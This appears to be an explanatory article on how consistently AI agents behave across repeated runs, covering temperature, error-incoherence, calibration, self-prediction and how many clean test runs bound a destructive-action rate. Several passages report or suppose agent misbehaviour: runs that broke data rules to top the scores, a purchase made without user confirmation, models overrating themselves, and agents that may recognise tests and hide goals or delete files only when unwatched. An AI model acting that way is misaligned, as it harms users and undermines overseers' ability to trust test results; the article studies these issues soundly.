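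For other agents, any temperature between 0 and 1 works about equally well. In *ToolFailBench* (2026), a test of tool use with 1,000 tasks, the reasoning model QwQ-32B scored 75.5 percent at temperature zero and 75.6 percent with sampling, but the number of runs that broke down into repetition fell from 34 to 22 with sampling. *3DCodeBench* (2026) reports no distinguishable difference between temperatures of 0, 0.7 and 1 for Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro, which wrote programs that generate 3D objects.

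Very high temperatures hurt performance. *Learning from Trials and Errors* (2026) reports that an agent planning physical tasks succeeded 52.6 percent of the time at temperature zero and 60.0 percent at 1.25. Its success rate dropped sharply at 1.75 and above. That agent generates several possible actions and chooses among them, so it benefits more from variety than an agent that carries out the first action it writes.

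In *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)* (2026), coding agents based on Qwen3.5 models worked normally at temperature 1 but solved nothing at temperature 2 under common sampling methods. The smallest model's commands turned into garbled text within a few turns. Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 replaces the odds between any two tokens with their square root, so a token a million times less likely than the most likely one becomes only a thousand times less likely. If the vocabulary contains 100,000 such tokens, their combined probability rises from about 9 percent to about 99 percent. With a sampling method that keeps only tokens with logits close to the highest, the two larger models solved 72 and 58 percent of the tasks even at temperature 2.

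A developer who sets the temperature to zero as a precaution may lose a large share of an agent's successes, or none. The only way to find out is to test the agent with and without this change.

### Fifteen models on two benchmarks

Other kinds of agents may vary more or less than coding agents. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The newest included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The models attempted 165 GAIA questions and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. The airline set originally had 50 tasks, but the team excluded 24 in which other researchers had found errors.

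Each agent attempted each task five times. The agents ran at temperature zero, except for reasoning models, which don't let users change the temperature and so ran at their default settings. This makes it harder to compare older models with newer ones, since the reasoning models had ordinary sampling randomness and the others mostly did not.

Outcome consistency was modest at best for every model, including the newest. Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months of releases, but the overall reliability score improved only slightly. The improvement was clearer on τ-bench, where agents have a fixed set of tools and a simulated database, than on GAIA, where they search the open web.

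The agents chose similar types of action from run to run but took them in different orders. The order doesn't matter if an agent is reading two files, but it does if the agent sometimes deletes a folder before backing it up. The amount of computation also varied widely between runs of the same task, especially on GAIA. Gemini and many of the Claude models took far more actions on harder questions, and for most models the cost of a run became less predictable as questions got harder.

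To test the effect of rewording, Rabanser and colleagues had GPT-4o write five new versions of each instruction with the same meaning. Most of the recent models handled the rewording well on τ-bench, but several lost a lot of accuracy on GAIA. The researchers suggest that an airline agent on τ-bench has only a few valid sequences of tool calls, so a slight misreading does limited damage. On the open web, a different reading of the question can lead to a very different search.

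Most agents coped well with technical problems. They recovered when the researchers made tools fail at random or changed the format of a tool's replies, for example by writing 14:00 as 2:00 PM. But an agent that can handle a broken tool may still fail because a user phrased the request differently.

The researchers also had GPT-4o read each full trajectory in the airline tasks and check whether the agent had made unauthorized changes, charged or refunded the wrong amount, skipped an identity check or let a customer talk it out of following a policy. The newest models broke these rules much less often than older ones. Wrong amounts were the most common violation, and severe violations were rare. But each model had only 130 runs (five for each of 26 tasks), too few to measure something that happens once in several hundred runs. The researchers also acknowledge that a model acting as judge makes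 mistakes.

Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they know more ways to solve a task. The pattern may also arise partly because a model that fails repeatedly counts as consistent. The researchers make a similar point about difficult GAIA questions, where some models become more consistent because they almost always fail.

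### Agents of late 2026

The models that Bjarnason and colleagues tested are well behind the best models of late 2026. Several newer studies include five or more runs of each task, so we can compare how often agents get mixed results.

*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh et al., 2026) tested seven models on 100 changes to large codebases, with partial credit for incomplete work. *OpenGameEval* (2026) covers 84 programming tasks in a game engine. *AgentLens* (2026) reports five repeat runs of GLM-5.1, a mid-range open-weight model, on 32 coding scenarios. *cua-speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang et al., 2026) had GPT-6 Astra use a mouse and keyboard to attempt 50 computer tasks from the OSWorld benchmark. The table counts only full successes.

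| Agent | Study | At least one success in five | Five successes in five | Mixed results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview on R2E-Gym | Bjarnason and colleagues | 53% | 16% | 37% |
| Devstral-2 on nano-agent | Bjarnason and colleagues | 76% | 49% | 27% |
| GLM-5.1 | *AgentLens* | 97% | 47% | 50% |
| Claude Fable 5 | *OpenGameEval* | 80% | 49% | 32% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Vrdoljak and colleagues | 47% | 9% | 38% |
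| GPT-6 Astra | Vrdoljak and colleagues | 36% | 15% | 21% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Aggarwal and colleagues | 88% | 84% | 4% |

Newer models don't clearly have fewer mixed results. The two rows for GPT-6 Astra suggest that the tasks matter at least as much as the model. The OSWorld tasks are short, averaging about six batches of actions, and Astra solved 42 of them every time and never solved six. Vrdoljak and colleagues chose their 100 tasks because they were difficult for current models, so many were probably near the limit of what Astra could do. The two studies also used different scaffolds and reasoning settings.

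Even on OSWorld, Astra did not always do a task the same way. One task was to clean up a column of movie titles in a spreadsheet. All five runs succeeded, but they took 7, 6, 5, 6 and 2 batches of actions. In the longest run, Astra entered formulas one row at a time, and in the shortest it filled the whole column at once.

Total scores in *ExpertCrowd-SWE* varied little between runs, with 95 percent intervals between ±0.4 and ±1.9 points. Claude Fable 5.1 had the most stable total but the least stable results on individual tasks, where its score typically varied by 17 points between runs. Averaging over 100 tasks reduces a variation of 17 points to about 1.7, and Fable 5.1's five totals happened to be even closer together than that. *EvoWeb* (2026) reports a standard deviation of 0.004 for Claude Fable 5's overall grade, but its results on individual tasks could still have varied widely.

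Users might see more variation than these figures suggest, because Vrdoljak and colleagues discarded and repeated runs that reached a limit on steps or output, including 27 by Claude Opus 5.5 and 55 by Gemini 3.8 Flash.

Differences between models are larger over longer series of runs. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran agents 20 times on each of 507 business tasks, such as changing a booking or processing a refund.

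| Model | Single run | At least one success in 20 | 20 successes in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | – | 47.5% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | – | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 89.4% | 10.9% |

Claude Opus 5 solved nearly half of the tasks every time. Qwen3.8-27B solved almost 90% of them at least once, but only about 11% every time. The 15-point gap between their single-run scores understates this difference in consistency.

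A newer model can also be less consistent than an older one with the same score. In *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra both succeeded in 44 percent of single runs. Over eight runs, Astra solved more tasks at least once (76 percent, compared with 64 percent for Sol) but fewer in all eight (13 percent, compared with 18 percent).

Three repeats are often too few to show how much an agent varies. *Unsatz* (2026), a test of scientific discovery in simulated worlds, gave GPT-6 Astra three attempts at each of 20 worlds, with different random noise in the data each time. Astra solved a similar number of worlds in each round (11, 13 and 13), but it solved eight worlds on some attempts and not on others.

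*Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) tested models on 30 problems with no valid solution. Claude Opus 5 rejected 23, 26 and 29 of them in three runs, but only 12 in a later run. The researchers could not tell whether Anthropic had changed the model or whether three runs were too few to show its normal variation.

Older and smaller models are therefore a reasonable guide to the general pattern, in which total scores are fairly stable between runs but results on many individual tasks change. They don't reliably predict how much a particular new agent will vary on a particular job, since the share of tasks with inconsistent results ranges from 4 to 21 percent even for the same new model. The findings on temperature apply least to new models, because developers can no longer change that setting on several of the leading ones.

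### When variation helps

Variation helps anyone who can check the results and try again. In the study by Bjarnason and colleagues, the largest gain from retries came at temperature zero, where five attempts instead of one raised Devstral-2's success rate on R2E-Gym by 24.9 points. Retries can evidently work without sampling randomness.

Vrdoljak and colleagues found that newer models also score higher when only the best of five runs on each task counts. Claude Fable 5.1's average score rose from 46.5 to 66.7 percent and Claude Opus 5.5's from 67.3 to 80.9. GPT-6 Astra, the most consistent of the seven models, rose less, from 63.7 to 71.4. The researchers suggest Opus 5.5 for users who can verify several attempts and Astra for users who need a single attempt to be right.

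On long tasks, a retry may get further without finishing. *SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) tested agents on 106 office tasks in real business software. Most tasks took over 100 steps, and agents earned points for passing intermediate checkpoints. For four models, the best of three attempts scored about 8 percentage points higher than a single attempt. But the score measures partial progress, and no model completed more than 3.8 percent of the tasks in a single attempt. An agent that passes each of 12 independent checkpoints 95 percent of the time would pass all 12, and so complete the task, only 54 percent of the time. Real checkpoints are not independent, because an early mistake, such as creating the wrong type of customer record, can make several later checkpoints fail.

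Shi and colleagues also restored the software to its original state before each task, which a user who wants to retry may not be able to do. The user may not even know that a retry is needed. Li and colleagues found that many failed runs ended normally after making valid changes to the database.

*Identical Runs, Different Results* had agents improve a program that predicts which flights will be late, and scored each program by how often it ranked a late flight above an on-time one. The original program scored 0.715. The median score was 0.741 with one attempt and 0.749 with the best of three. Most of the benefit of choosing the best attempt came from avoiding bad runs. With the best of ten, the score at the 5th percentile rose by 0.024, while the score at the 95th rose by only 0.008.

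Ten of the 312 runs in that part of the study broke the task's rules on data, for example by training on a file meant only for evaluation. Those ten included the seven highest scores, so choosing by score alone would have favored runs that broke the rules. The researchers rejected such runs before choosing the best result, but rejecting a run afterward would not restore anything an agent had deleted. At the same average rate of about 3 percent, ten attempts would have a 28 percent chance of including at least one violation.

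## Are failures random or systematic, and can they be foreseen?

An agent that keeps failing a task may make the same mistake every time or a different one each time. Statisticians call the constant part of an error bias and the changing part variance. Suppose two agents have to book a meeting for 3 p.m. One misreads the time zone and always books 4 p.m. The other books 2 p.m. in half of its runs and 4 p.m. in the rest. If $x$ is the time an agent books, $\bar x$ its average over many runs and $t$ the correct time, then

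$$\mathbb{E}\left[(x-t)^2\right] = (\bar x-t)^2+\mathbb{E}\left[(x-\bar x)^2\right]$$

The left side is the average squared error, which is 1 for both agents because they are always an hour off. The right side is the sum of the squared bias and the variance. For the agent with the time-zone problem, the squared bias is 1 and the variance is 0. The erratic agent's bookings average 3 p.m., so its squared bias is 0 and its variance is 1.

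### Error-incoherence

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) used this split to ask how very capable AI systems will fail. Many people who work on AI safety worry about a system that consistently and competently pursues the wrong goal. Sohl-Dickstein (2023), one of the paper's authors, had questioned whether a highly intelligent AI would be so consistent, since humans are intelligent and often "a hot mess".

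The paper's main measure is error-incoherence, the share of a model's total error that comes from variance:

$$\text{error-incoherence}=\frac{\sum_i \text{variance}_i}{\sum_i \left(\text{bias}_i^2+\text{variance}_i\right)}$$

The sums run over the questions in a test. A value of 0 means the model makes the same errors every time, and a value of 1 means all of its error is inconsistent. The textbook way to measure bias and variance is usually to train a model many times. Hägele and colleagues instead kept each model fixed and took at least 30 samples per question. Every sample had a different random seed, and on the multiple-choice tests the worked examples in the prompt also changed, so some of the variance measured on those tests comes from changes in the input.

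The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, which were current in the summer of 2025. The tasks included science questions (GPQA), general knowledge (MMLU), coding (SWE-bench), and questions about risky attitudes, such as a model's view of being disconnected. For coding, they recorded which of a task's unit tests the agent's code passed in each run and compared that result with passing every test.

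The measure has a simple meaning when the only possible results are pass and fail. If a task's success rate is $p$, the average squared error is $1-p$, the squared bias is $(1-p)^2$ and the variance is $p(1-p)$. Over a set of tasks, error-incoherence is then

$$\frac{\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)}{\sum_i (1-p_i)}$$

which is the chance that a failed run would have succeeded on a second try. It is 0 for agent A from the earlier example, which always fails the same two tasks, and 0.5 for agent B, which succeeds half the time on all four. But pass-or-fail results can't distinguish an agent that repeats one mistake from an agent that fails in a new way each time. Both would get a value of 0.

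In every setting, error-incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning or the number of actions. Harder questions take longer, so Hägele and colleagues also compared answers to the same question, splitting them at the median length. The longer half was much more incoherent, although about as accurate. Coding runs with more actions showed the same pattern.

This is good evidence of a correlation, but it doesn't prove that longer reasoning makes a model erratic. On some questions, a short argument may lead to only one or two of the answers, while a long one could lead to any of them. When the researchers told models to reason longer, error-incoherence fell slightly for all of them except Sonnet 4. It seems more likely that a model tends to write more when it is already unsure.

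Model size had mixed effects. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. Their remaining errors became more consistent on easy questions and somewhat less consistent on the hardest, though the researchers call that last trend noisy. The researchers also trained small models to imitate, step by step, a program that searches for the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these models got larger, their bias fell much faster than their variance.

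Averaging several answers reduces variance. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged them in groups. The variance fell in inverse proportion to the size of the group, while the bias stayed the same. They point out that averaging is impractical for agents acting in the world, because someone would have to undo the effects of each attempt before the next one.

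### Will future failures look like accidents?

Hägele and colleagues infer that advanced AI's failures at complex tasks will probably be inconsistent and serve no stable goal. In their blog post, they compare such failures to industrial accidents and imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry.

One problem with this inference is that the ratio can rise even when a system becomes safer, with less bias and less variance. This happened in the GAIA experiment by Mustahsan and colleagues. On the easiest questions, GPT-4o failed 77 percent of the time and GPT-5 failed 38 percent. The variance between runs fell from 0.078 to 0.054, but the squared bias fell proportionally more, from about 0.70 to 0.32. As a result, error-incoherence, calculated from these figures, rose from 0.10 to 0.14. Most of the error was still bias for both models.

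Inconsistent outcomes also don't rule out a stable goal. An agent that has learned to make disk-space warnings disappear by any means might delete log files in one run, delete backups in another and switch off the warning in a third. Some goals even require variation. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, the best strategy is to play at random. Consistent failure doesn't imply a goal either, since an agent can get the time zone wrong every time without having a goal of being late.

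In the post *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, a user called RobertM accuses the paper of switching between its technical definition of incoherence and the ordinary meaning of the word. Under the technical definition, a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as extremely incoherent, but RobertM argues that this doesn't show it would fail to pursue harmful goals coherently. RobertM also disputes the paper's claim about model size, saying that in most of the experiments larger models were as coherent as smaller ones or more so. For Google's Gemma 3 models, incoherence fell as size increased in four of five groups of questions and rose slightly in the hardest group.

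One of the researchers replied that "coherence" had caused a lot of confusion and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise. The researcher also accepted that some of the writing overstated the implications for superintelligent systems. Sohl-Dickstein apologized for parts of the blog post and revised it, but defended the paper. By his count, two of the three kinds of evidence on size show a positive relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence. However, those two are a survey in which people ranked animals, organizations and AI models by intelligence and coherence, and the experiment with small models trained to imitate a search program.

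Sohl-Dickstein also accepted the example with the tiny bias and called it a much better position to be in. He argued that if such a model pursued a goal nobody had trained it to pursue, the goal would at least vary between runs and over time. His conclusion would follow if the measured outcomes revealed the model's goals, but the agent with the disk-space warnings shows that outcomes can vary while the goal stays the same.

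The critics seem right about the inference and size, but the finding about length looks solid. Sohl-Dickstein calls it extremely robust, and RobertM says the paper could honestly have reported it. It is also the most relevant finding for agents, because their runs are long. Hägele and colleagues suggest that variance builds up over a run unless something corrects it. Agents do correct some of their own errors. *Failure as a Process* (2026), a study of command-line coding agents, found that 71 percent of successful runs had recovered from at least one error. In failed runs, the agents often kept trying plausible fixes for the wrong cause.

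### How often agents repeat their mistakes

Other experiments show that agents repeat many of their mistakes. In *Confident and Wrong*, Mehta (2026) ran four models five times on each of 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks, at a temperature of 0.5. GPT-5 submitted a fix in all 250 of its runs, but only 44 percent of its fixes passed the tests. On 19 of the tasks, all five of its fixes failed.

| Model | Share of runs that passed | Tasks with five submitted fixes, all wrong | Share of all failed runs that came from these tasks |
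|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 65% | 7 of 50 | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50% | 4 of 50 | 16% |
| GPT-5 | 44% | 19 of 50 | 68% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 18% | 33 of 50 | 80% |

On almost every task, either all five runs passed or none did, which would be unlikely if most failures were bad luck. Five failures still don't prove that an agent would always fail, because an agent with a 10 percent chance of success fails five times in a row 59 percent of the time.

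Mehta concludes, on weaker evidence, that the agents rebuilt the same wrong fix each time. GPT-5's five fixes for a task it always failed shared on average 36 percent of their code tokens, compared with 5 percent for fixes to unrelated tasks. But any two attempts to repair the same bug will probably edit the same file and use the same variable names. Comparing wrong fixes with correct ones for the same bug would be a better test.

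These results are compatible with those of Hägele and colleagues, who found that failures become less consistent as runs get longer but did not find that most failures are random. Mehta also found that consistently wrong submissions were somewhat more common where runs were short.

Voting among several runs also reveals repeated mistakes, because a majority can correct occasional errors but not those that most runs share. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, had four models answer 200 questions with search tools, ten times each. Taking the majority answer of three runs raised accuracy by at most 2 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made 61 percent of its errors on questions where it followed at most two different sequences of actions in ten runs, compared with 25 percent for Llama 3.1 70B.

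Using several different models doesn't necessarily help either. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) had 15 small models make rough numerical estimates. Any two models' average errors on the same questions were strongly correlated, at about 0.65 by measures that limit the influence of outliers. On two of the four sets of questions, averaging across all the models did not reduce the bias at all. If their errors had been independent, averaging would have reduced it almost fourfold. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tend to share more of their errors. A second model asked to check an agent's plan may therefore make the same mistake as the agent.

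Random and systematic failures have different remedies. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) suggests sorting tasks by whether an agent always succeeds, always fails or has mixed results. Tighter control over how the agent carries out a task may help when results are mixed, but tasks it always fails probably need a better model.

### A systematic failure can still be a surprise

Whether a failure is random or systematic doesn't determine whether anyone could have foreseen it. The developer of the folder-tidying agent is surprised that it always deletes folders with names ending in "old", but a developer who knows about the random one-in-500 deletion can plan for it.

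Mehta's coding study found a systematic fault that ordinary testing would miss. Mehta fixed the bug before the agents started but still gave them the original bug report. The agents should have noticed this and changed nothing, but they edited the correct code in 60 to 90 percent of runs, depending on the model. SWE-bench would not reveal this fault because each of its tasks contains a real bug. Developers can now expect the fault because Mehta has measured it.

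An agent's consistency on one task is also a poor guide to its behavior on others. *Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents* (2026) found that an agent can behave the same way each time it repeats a task without following a coherent strategy across different tasks.

An explanation of one failure can help predict others if it holds in new cases. *ProbeAgent* (2026) automates this test by proposing a cause for a failure, building new tasks that keep the suspected cause but change the context, and running the same agent on them. For the folder agent, it might keep the ending "old" and vary everything else. In trials on ten benchmarks, it collected 1,244 explained failures and grouped them into 536 descriptions of failure types. But the method starts from a failure that someone has already seen.

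### Does the agent know when it has failed?

An agent could warn its user by stating how confident it is in its work. Researchers check such statements for calibration, meaning that the stated confidence matches the success rate. An agent that reports 80 percent confidence on many tasks should succeed on about 80 percent of them. Researchers also check discrimination, which is whether the agent reports higher confidence when it has succeeded than when it has failed.

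To measure calibration, they sort the answers into groups by stated confidence and compare each group's average confidence $\bar c_b$ with its success rate $\bar y_b$. The calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers $n_b$ in each group. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence $c_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure:

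$$\text{calibration error}=\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\left|\bar y_b-\bar c_b\right| \qquad \text{Brier score}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i-y_i)^2$$

Discrimination, also known as AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

Suppose three agents each succeed on 50 of 100 tasks but state their confidence differently:

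| What the agent states | Calibration error | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% on every task | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 90% on its successes, 80% on its failures | 0.45 | 1 | 0.325 |
| 90% on 50 tasks (45 successes), 10% on the other 50 (5 successes) | 0 | 0.9 | 0.09 |

The agent that always reports 50 percent confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its user can't tell which results to check. The agent that reports 90 or 80 percent is badly overconfident, but a user who learned the pattern could catch every failure by rejecting everything below 85 percent. The Brier score reflects both calibration and how well an agent's confidence separates successes from failures. Lower scores are better, and the third agent's is by far the lowest.

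Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models on GAIA and τ-bench and asked each agent after every task to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. Calibration, or how closely an agent's confidence matches its actual success rate, has improved noticeably in recent models, especially Claude models. Discrimination, or how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, has generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models do worse than older ones.

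GAIA is easier for the agents to judge than τ-bench, although the trends can suggest otherwise. Discrimination has improved on τ-bench, but it started from almost nothing. For most models, discarding the least confident τ-bench results worked no better than discarding results at random. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. On GAIA, most models could improve their accuracy somewhat by leaving out answers they were unsure of. Agents were also severely overconfident on τ-bench, while Claude Opus 4.7 was consistently underconfident on GAIA.

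The agent rates its confidence after finishing the task, so a low rating can prompt a user to check an answer but comes too late to stop a deletion. These results don't show whether an agent would do better or worse if it rated its confidence before each risky step.

Agreement between runs may be a better warning sign than stated confidence. In Mehta's experiment with search questions, variation between an agent's runs detected wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.74, compared with 0.48 to 0.55 for the agent's own confidence rating. Three of the four models were right on 87 to 88 percent of questions where three runs gave the same answer, compared with 74 to 82 percent for single runs on all questions. However, the three runs agreed on only 54 to 62 percent of questions, and those were probably easier on average. Agreement hardly helped for Gemini 3 Pro. Comparing runs also can't reveal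 a mistake that an agent makes every time. Where actions have lasting effects, the developer needs a sandbox for the extra runs.

### Predicting success from outside

An outside observer can try to predict whether an agent will succeed without running it. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, adapted a method that testing organizations use to compare students who have answered different exam questions. It gives each model an ability $\theta_m$, each scaffold an ability $\theta_s$ and each task a difficulty $\beta_j$. The predicted chance of success is

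$$P(\text{success})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_m+\theta_s-\beta_j)}}$$

The chance of success is 50 percent if the combined ability equals the task's difficulty, and 88 percent if it is 2 points higher. The researchers estimate the abilities from past results, and the difficulty of a new task from its description, the code it concerns, the tests and the correct solution.

The method's AUROC, here the chance that a successful attempt gets a higher prediction than a failed one, was between 0.76 and 0.84 on new tasks from four coding benchmarks. A baseline that ignores the task and predicts each agent's average success rate achieved 0.66 to 0.73, because some agents are much better than others. On a benchmark that was new to the method, the best versions reached 0.70 and 0.74. The AUROC was highest, at 0.92 to 0.93, for new combinations of a familiar model and a familiar scaffold on tasks with known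 results.

A developer giving an agent a real task has no correct solution to feed into the predictor. When one version of the method used only the problem description, the AUROC on new tasks fell to between 0.71 and 0.79. On one benchmark about making programs faster, this was no better than the baseline. These predictors can help a developer choose which tasks to give an agent, but their predictions about any single task are far from certain. They also predict only whether the agent will pass the tests, and an agent that passes may still have deleted something the tests don't check.

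### Can a model predict its own behavior?

A developer could ask a model what it would do. Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested this in *Strangers to Themselves* with nine behavioral evaluations, including ones on bias, lying under pressure and breaking rules as an agent. The models included Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. In one evaluation, a user pushes back after a model answers a question correctly. The researchers measured how often each model abandoned its answer in different school and university subjects, and asked the model to predict these rates.

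The table shows the average correlation between predicted and measured rates. A correlation of 1 means that the two rise and fall exactly in line, and 0 means that they show no such tendency.

| Source of the prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The model's answer about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model's answer about itself, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
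| The model's answer about "capable AI agents in general", after seeing the questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, after seeing the questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behavior | 0.53 |

A model's predictions about itself were no more informative than its predictions about AI agents in general, and the best predictor of its behavior was how other models behaved. Larger models were not detectably better at predicting their own behavior. Their one consistent bias was to describe themselves too favorably. For harmful behaviors, they predicted rates about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for a generic agent.

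Earlier studies in which models predicted themselves fairly well are consistent with this result because they tested something narrower. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes work in which Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 were somewhat successful at predicting their own output for a given prompt, and work by Binder and others in which models with special training predicted their own behavior better than other trained models did. Blandfort and Pawar asked for rates across many situations, which is closer to what a developer needs to know. They also trained four models on records of their own behavior. The models' predictions improved on the kind of behavior in the training data, but the training also changed that behavior, so the predictions partly described how the models had behaved before it.

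Neither method worked well for agents that have to follow a company's rules. On one evaluation of customer-service agents, a model's predictions about itself had a correlation of 0.11 with its actual behavior, even after it saw the opening of each task. The correlation for other models' behavior was −0.09. Models differ more from one another on this evaluation than on questions of knowledge, so a developer can't rely on experience with another model. This kind of evaluation is also the most similar to an agent deciding whether it may delete something.

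### Tests and real use

If nobody can reliably predict an agent's behavior, the developer has to test it, and the results are useful only if the agent behaves the same way in real use. Rabanser and colleagues list several products that failed in use after their makers had judged them capable in internal tests. OpenAI's Operator, for example, bought something without the user's confirmation. Such cases show that the tests missed something, but not whether the failure came from a rare random sample, an input nobody had tried, or some difference between the test and the real situation.

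Blandfort and Pawar measured how well one test predicts another. They had a language model write new scenarios from the descriptions of their evaluations, then compared how each model behaved in the new scenarios and the original ones. The correlation was only 0.14, and giving the scenario writer the original test questions as a guide did not improve it. The correlation was much higher, at 0.56, for one evaluation of whether agents take actions such as blackmail or leaking information. A developer's invented tests may predict behavior in real use no better than these scenarios predicted each other, and could well do worse.

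Small changes in the setup can also affect a model's behavior. Claude Sonnet 5 refused to answer one of the researchers' questions about its own behavior when its reasoning was turned off, but answered the same question when reasoning was on.

A model may also behave differently because it recognizes a test. Test folders often have tidy contents, made-up names and no owner who would miss the files. These clues are part of the model's input, so they could change its behavior even with greedy decoding. Several of the frontier models that Blandfort and Pawar tested hardly ever misbehaved in the agent evaluations, so their behavior showed almost no variation. The researchers could not rule out that the models had recognized the tests.

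This possibility also limits what can be learned from error-incoherence. RobertM objected that Hägele and colleagues had assumed that AI systems do not hide their real goals. Sohl-Dickstein replied that the errors of a system that did so would be measured as bias, because it would consistently bring about an outcome nobody wanted. But this bias would appear only in situations where the system misbehaved. If an agent asked before deleting whenever it recognized a test, its deletions would have zero measured bias and variance, however many times the test was repeated.

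## How many clean runs show that a destructive action is rare?

Even if an agent behaves in tests exactly as it does in real use, a test in which it deletes nothing only limits how often deletions could be happening. It doesn't show that the agent will never delete anything. After 300 clean runs, a developer can be fairly confident that the rate is below 1 percent, though this depends on which runs they were.

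### The zero-failure bound

Let $p$ be the chance that one run includes a destructive action. If the runs are independent, the chance that all $n$ of them are clean is $(1-p)^n$. This chance shrinks as $p$ grows, so a long clean record makes high rates implausible. By convention, statisticians rule out any rate that would produce such a record less than 5 percent of the time. The highest rate that remains satisfies $(1-p)^n=0.05$, which gives

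$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation, often called the rule of three, works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

| Clean runs | Highest rate not ruled out | Chance of missing a rate of 1 in 100 | Chance of missing a rate of 1 in 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 61% | 90% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 37% | 82% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 5% | 55% |
| 1,500 | 0.2% | almost 0 | 5% |
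| 30,000 | 0.01% | almost 0 | almost 0 |

The developer who tried the folder agent once on each of fifty folders can therefore rule out only rates above 5.8 percent. If the true rate were 1 percent, a test of 100 runs would show no destructive action more than a third of the time.

Showing that a rate is ten times lower takes ten times as many runs. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, list 30,000 clean trials for a rate of 1 in 10,000 at 95 percent confidence, and 46,000 at 99 percent. Lower confidence requires fewer runs. *CORE-RL* (2026), which covers tests of learned control policies, uses 90 percent confidence, at which about 45 clean episodes rule out rates above 5 percent. At 95 percent confidence, it would take 59. The rate an agent needs to stay below depends on what it has permission to do.

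The 95 percent means that if the true rate were above the limit, fewer than 5 percent of such tests would come out clean. To say how probable it is that this agent's rate is low, the developer also needs a prior belief about the rate. A developer who starts out considering every rate from 0 to 100 percent equally likely would conclude after 300 clean runs that the rate is below 1 percent with a probability of about 95 percent. One who knew that the previous version deleted files in 3 percent of its runs should be less confident.

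A clean test is also weak evidence for one low failure rate over another. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that a system with a 1 percent failure rate has less than a 5 percent chance of getting through 299 prompts without a failure. But a system with a 0.5 percent failure rate would pass the same test only 22 percent of the time, so a pass shifts the odds toward the lower rate by a factor of about 4.5. Shifting them tenfold takes 458 clean prompts.

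If the agent deletes something in one of the runs, the limit rises to about 4.7/n, and the developer needs 473 runs to show a rate below 1 percent. If the developer then fixes the cause, the count should probably go back to zero, because the fix produces a different agent. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, warn that a fix can introduce a new fault, and that the only way to become confident that it hasn't is to run the software for a long time without seeing one. This seems even more important for agents, since a sentence added to the instructions can affect every later decision.

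The ordinary bound is valid only if the developer fixed the number of runs in advance. A developer who checks the results as they come in and stops when they look good can't rely on it. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) describes an upper bound on the chance that the next input will cause a failure of a kind not yet seen. This bound stays valid however often the developer checks the results, so testing can stop once it falls below a chosen threshold.

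### What counts as one run

Ladkin and Littlewood point out that for a deterministic program, the input alone determines whether the output is right. The only randomness is in which inputs arrive. The same holds for an agent on a bitwise deterministic server with frozen tools, so 300 runs of one scenario count as one observation. Fifty folders run a thousand times each count as fifty observations, so the upper limit on the rate of destructive actions stays at 5.8 percent instead of falling to 0.006 percent.

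With random sampling, repeating a scenario adds information, but how much depends on how the risk varies between scenarios. Suppose two agents each delete something in 1 percent of runs overall. The first has a 1 percent chance of deleting in every scenario. The second always deletes in 1 percent of scenarios and never in the others. A developer has time for 300 runs and picks the scenarios at random.

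| Test plan | Chance of missing the problem, first agent | Chance of missing the problem, second agent |
|---|---|---|
| 300 scenarios, one run each | 5% | 5% |
| 30 scenarios, 10 runs each | 5% | 74% |
| 1 scenario, 300 runs | 5% | 99% |

The developer doesn't know in advance which kind of agent this is. With a fixed number of runs, using more scenarios never makes a miss more likely, so it is the safer choice. A developer who has only 30 scenarios can still get a valid limit by counting scenarios instead of runs. If all 300 runs are clean, the limit on the rate is 9.5 percent, whichever kind of agent it is.

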